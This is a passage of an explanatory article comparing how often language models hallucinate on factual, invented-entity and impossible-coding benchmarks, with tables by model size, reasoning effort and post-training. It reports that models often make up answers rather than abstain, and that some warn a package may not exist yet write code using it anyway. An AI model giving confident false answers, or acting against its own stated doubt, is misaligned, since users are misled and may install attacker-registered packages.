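|---|---|---|---|---|---|
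| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 55.9% | 90.9% | 40.1% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55.3% | 49.9% | 22.3% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |

The two Gemini 3 models are the clearest case of a hallucination rate changing while accuracy stays nearly the same. Figures published by Jackson and colleagues as of March 2026 imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 1,070 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro on the 6,000 questions, and only 39 fewer right ones. The improvement did not depend on storing more of the facts in the test, though the results do not show what Google changed.

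Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave false answers to about 22% of the questions. Claude Fable 5 answered about 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Accuracy and hallucination rate can also rise together. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 set a record for accuracy at 67.2%, but its hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, so the two changes cancelled out in the index. By contrast, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

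On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Per 1,000 questions, Fable gave about 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones, while Carbon gave about 586 right and 46 wrong. Fable would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good.

Carbon's result is also better than the simulation by Yona and colleagues might suggest. In that simulation, a similar cut in errors eliminated 28–52% of the right answers for models with a typical ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. About 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable's, and Carbon gave only 14% fewer right answers. Carbon may therefore be unusually good at making this distinction. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two models have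 learned different facts and Carbon may have been able to answer many more questions correctly than it did.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It was not in the top three by score, so its accuracy can't have been much above 49%. It may have left unanswered some questions it could have answered correctly, or it may have learned fewer facts than Carbon.

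Scores have risen quickly, through both lower hallucination rates and higher accuracy. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to higher accuracy. By September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the same version of the benchmark.

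Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro at its release, three points below its later figure. Results from versions 1 and 1.1 are not comparable, because most models score lower on version 1.1 but Fable 5.1 scores three points higher. On version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so there is no sign that models did better by having seen the public ones.

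### Small and large models from the same developer

Comparisons between companies mix the effect of size with many other differences, so the next table compares models within four families, since models from one family usually have more in common. It uses the March 2026 results from version 1 of the benchmark and lists the smallest model in each family first. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, but they sell these as smaller and larger versions.

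| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Overall error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 75% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 31% | 89% | 61% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18% | 56% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 32% |
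| Claude 4.5 Opus | 46% | 60% | 32% |

Accuracy rose with size in every family, as expected under both views. But the largest model in each family also had a higher hallucination rate than the smallest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if reliability came automatically with size. The largest model gave fewer wrong answers overall than the smallest only in Qwen3.5. Llama 3.1 70B's share of correct answers was 11 percentage points higher than the 8B version's, and its share of incorrect answers was 22 points higher.

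Part of the rise may come from how the hallucination rate is calculated. It covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A larger model answers more of the easier questions correctly, so its rate is based on a different, harder set. It also knows something about more of the subjects in that set, and a half-familiar name can prompt a guess, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. A higher rate in a larger model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its developer trained it to be less cautious.

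This cannot explain the differences between models of similar size. Among models with about one billion parameters, the hallucination rate was 67% for Llama 3.2 1B, 84% for Gemma 3 1B and 97% for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. MiniCPM5-1B, tested later on the same version, had a rate of 1%. Wrong answers made up at most about 1% of all its replies, a lower share than for any of the large models above.

MiniCPM5-1B is not a very useful source of facts, though. The other three models answered only 4–7% of the questions correctly, and a model can get a very low hallucination rate just by declining almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B's result shows that a tiny model can avoid guessing, but we would need a measure of discrimination to tell whether it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right.

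### More reasoning from the same model

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason longer before it answers. This allows a cleaner comparison because the facts stored in the weights stay the same. The March 2026 results include many models tested both with and without reasoning. Each cell below gives accuracy, then hallucination rate.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
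|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41%, 75% | 46%, 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38%, 66% | 40%, 46% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29%, 90% | 38%, 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29%, 61% | 44%, 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23%, 48% | 34%, 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21%, 66% | 27%, 95% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of all six models, but it lowered the hallucination rate of three and raised that of the other three. The contrast between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is striking because they are successive models from one company.

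The amount of reasoning also affects reliability. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 answered 38% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 61%, about the same rate as without reasoning. At its highest effort, its accuracy rose another 6 points, but its hallucination rate rose 19 points. In this case, the first increase in effort mostly added right answers, while the second added slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

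These six models were picked from a long list, so they don't establish how often reasoning helps. They do show that the tendency to guess can rise or fall when accuracy increases. That fits the earlier evidence on reinforcement learning, where the effect on abstention depended on which replies earned a reward.

### Names that refer to nothing

A question about a real but obscure fact tests both whether a model knows the answer and whether it holds back when it doesn't. If the question is about something that does not exist, there is no fact to know, so the model can only recognise this or make something up.

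Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 such names for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" (from "nuclear chemistry") and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, then asked models whether each thing existed, what its name meant, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination, and the rates below are shares of all questions.

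| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

Each figure is the average over the four types of question. The Qwen 3 results fit the capability view up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32B model did about as badly as the 1.7B model on events, works and places. Llama 3 70B hallucinated about twice as often as the 8B version on terms and about four times as often on the other three types.

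Size alone therefore does not determine how a model responds to an invented name. But some smaller models have low hallucination rates partly because they are generally reluctant to answer. Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B also declined relatively often when asked about common, real things.

The wording of the question often mattered more than the model's size. Llama 3 70B wrongly said an invented term was real 11% of the time when asked whether it existed, but made up a meaning 51% of the time when asked what the term meant. The model evidently had enough information to reject many of these terms, but failed to use it when the question assumed they were real. Giving the model more facts would not fix this, but training it to check the assumption might.

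Further training can also change the hallucination rate a great deal without changing the model's size. On invented medical terms, the general model Gemma 3 4B hallucinated 90% of the time, and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, 47%. On invented legal terms, the rate rose from 64% for Mistral 7B to 90% for its legal version, SaulLM 7B. The legal training seems to have made the model more likely to explain law that doesn't exist.

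People rarely ask about invented things like the Battle for Wagner, so it matters whether these results carry over to real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.76) but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32). The rates may also understate false information, because 17% of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen checked by hand contained a false statement about a related subject.

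### Impossible code and invented packages

This problem affects programmers when a model writes code that uses a package nobody has published. Attackers can register the package names that models tend to invent, so anyone who follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how 17 open models respond to 270 impossible programming requests. They distinguish hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting program that stops one item too early has an ordinary bug, while importing a package that doesn't exist is a hallucination because the code can't be fixed as long as it relies on that package.

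Some requests were impossible in theory, such as one for an exact count of the distinct items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory, however many items there were. Others named a plausible package, file or feature that does not exist, such as `serde_ultra` for Rust. The table shows how often models of each size hallucinated on each kind of request. The last column is a subset of the one before it.

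| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible invented entities | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks (the correlation between size and hallucination was −0.71) and somewhat better at recognising invented entities (−0.47). In a sample of 17 models, the weaker correlation could have arisen by chance.

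This difference resembles the one between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model that understands why exact counting needs memory can reject versions of the request it has never seen. But no principle determines whether a package called `serde_ultra` exists, and the name looks just like those of real packages. Models went along with misspelled package names, which look wrong, only 14% of the time, but with invented JavaScript packages 94% of the time.

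The best comparison of size alone is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a family and training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of requests overall. The larger model did slightly better on the theoretical tasks (26% compared with 30%) and no better on invented entities (80% compared with 79%).

Models of equal size could differ far more than these two. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B hallucinated on 37% of requests, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which reasons before it answers, hallucinated on 68%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study with 671 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 53% and accepted all the invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

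MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the one large exception on invented entities, hallucinating on only 31% of those requests. But on 28 of the study's 361 prompts, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never produced an answer. Eight of those prompts were ordinary tasks that it could have completed.

The models could evidently have refused many more of the impossible requests before they began to turn away reasonable ones. Dasu and colleagues paired the impossible requests with 91 similar but solvable ones, and across all the models, only one of 1,547 replies to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

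In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, but wrote the code anyway. Such warnings accompanied 29% of the hallucinations from the three best models and only 4% of those from the two oldest. As these models became more capable, they seem to have improved faster at spotting bad requests than at refusing them.

The study probably makes size look more helpful than it is, because the 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, while the five larger ones ran at full precision. Compression can damage a model, so it may explain some of the difference between the groups. All 17 models are also open, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

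Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the official registries, which requires no improvement in the model. But this check would miss the 18% of hallucinations about invented entities in which the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the invented name to it, because that code contained no false package.

### Two models with equal knowledge

All these comparisons would be easier to interpret if the models had the same amount of knowledge. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) happened to find two models with equal knowledge among the 25 they tested in *KGHaluBench*. They picked subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these could be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first tested whether the reply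 described the right subject, and then whether the three facts were correct.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of their replies. In those replies, both got the requested facts wrong about 52% of the time. As far as the test could measure, the two models had the same amount of knowledge, both for recognising subjects and for giving details about them.

Llama and Gemma behaved very differently on the other 61.2% of subjects. Llama abstained on 31.2% of all the questions and described something wrong or unrelated on 30.0%. Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described something wrong or unrelated on 58.7%. A Gemma user would have received nearly twice as many of these bad descriptions, and no more correct ones. This is direct evidence of separability in the behavioural sense, and it is consistent with the two models differing only in how readily they abstain.

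The check on subjects agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. That error rate is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 29 points unless the check misjudged one model's writing style far more often than the other's.

The rest of the study supports part of the capability view. Excluding abstentions, models with 8–32 billion parameters failed to describe the right subject in 55% of their replies on average, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. Errors in the requested facts fell less, by about 25 percentage points from about 52%. About 40% of the more capable models' replies contained exactly one incorrect fact. A single error in a mostly correct reply may be harder for a reader to notice than a reply about the wrong person.

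The commercial models still differed in how often they abstained. GPT-5 mini abstained on half of the questions and GPT-5 on a tenth. GPT-5 mini described the wrong thing on about 4% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 7%. But Robertson and colleagues caution that a model that abstains too often is of limited use.

### What these comparisons leave uncontrolled

Post-training is the most serious confound in nearly all of these results. A 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same company may have had different example replies, rewards and amounts of reinforcement learning. If the larger one hallucinates more, the cause may be its size or any of these differences. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes with the same recipe, measure how well each separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and compare the models at the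 same coverage. The gpt-oss pair comes closest, but it covers only programming and two sizes.

The problem weakens any claim that growth itself makes models hallucinate more. It does much less to weaken the claim that the hallucination rate can vary independently of capability, since on that view differences in post-training are one of the things that should affect the rate.

A commercial model's score may include answers from another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions given to Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's accuracy and hallucination rate therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

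Benchmarks also favour hard questions, which can hide progress on easy ones. AA-Omniscience, for example, doesn't capture a drop in errors on everyday subjects. OpenAI's test on conversations with user-flagged errors is closer to ordinary use, and GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' hallucination rates differed by 41 points on AA-Omniscience. The improvement therefore appeared both in recall without tools and in replies to real requests, but Astra was also the more capable model.

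People may also ask better models harder questions, which can completely hide an improvement. Suppose an older model is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and a newer model on 2% and 20%. If one in ten questions to the older model is hard, 7.5% of its answers are wrong. If people trust the newer model more, and half of their questions to it are hard, 11% of its answers are wrong, even though it is better at both kinds of question.
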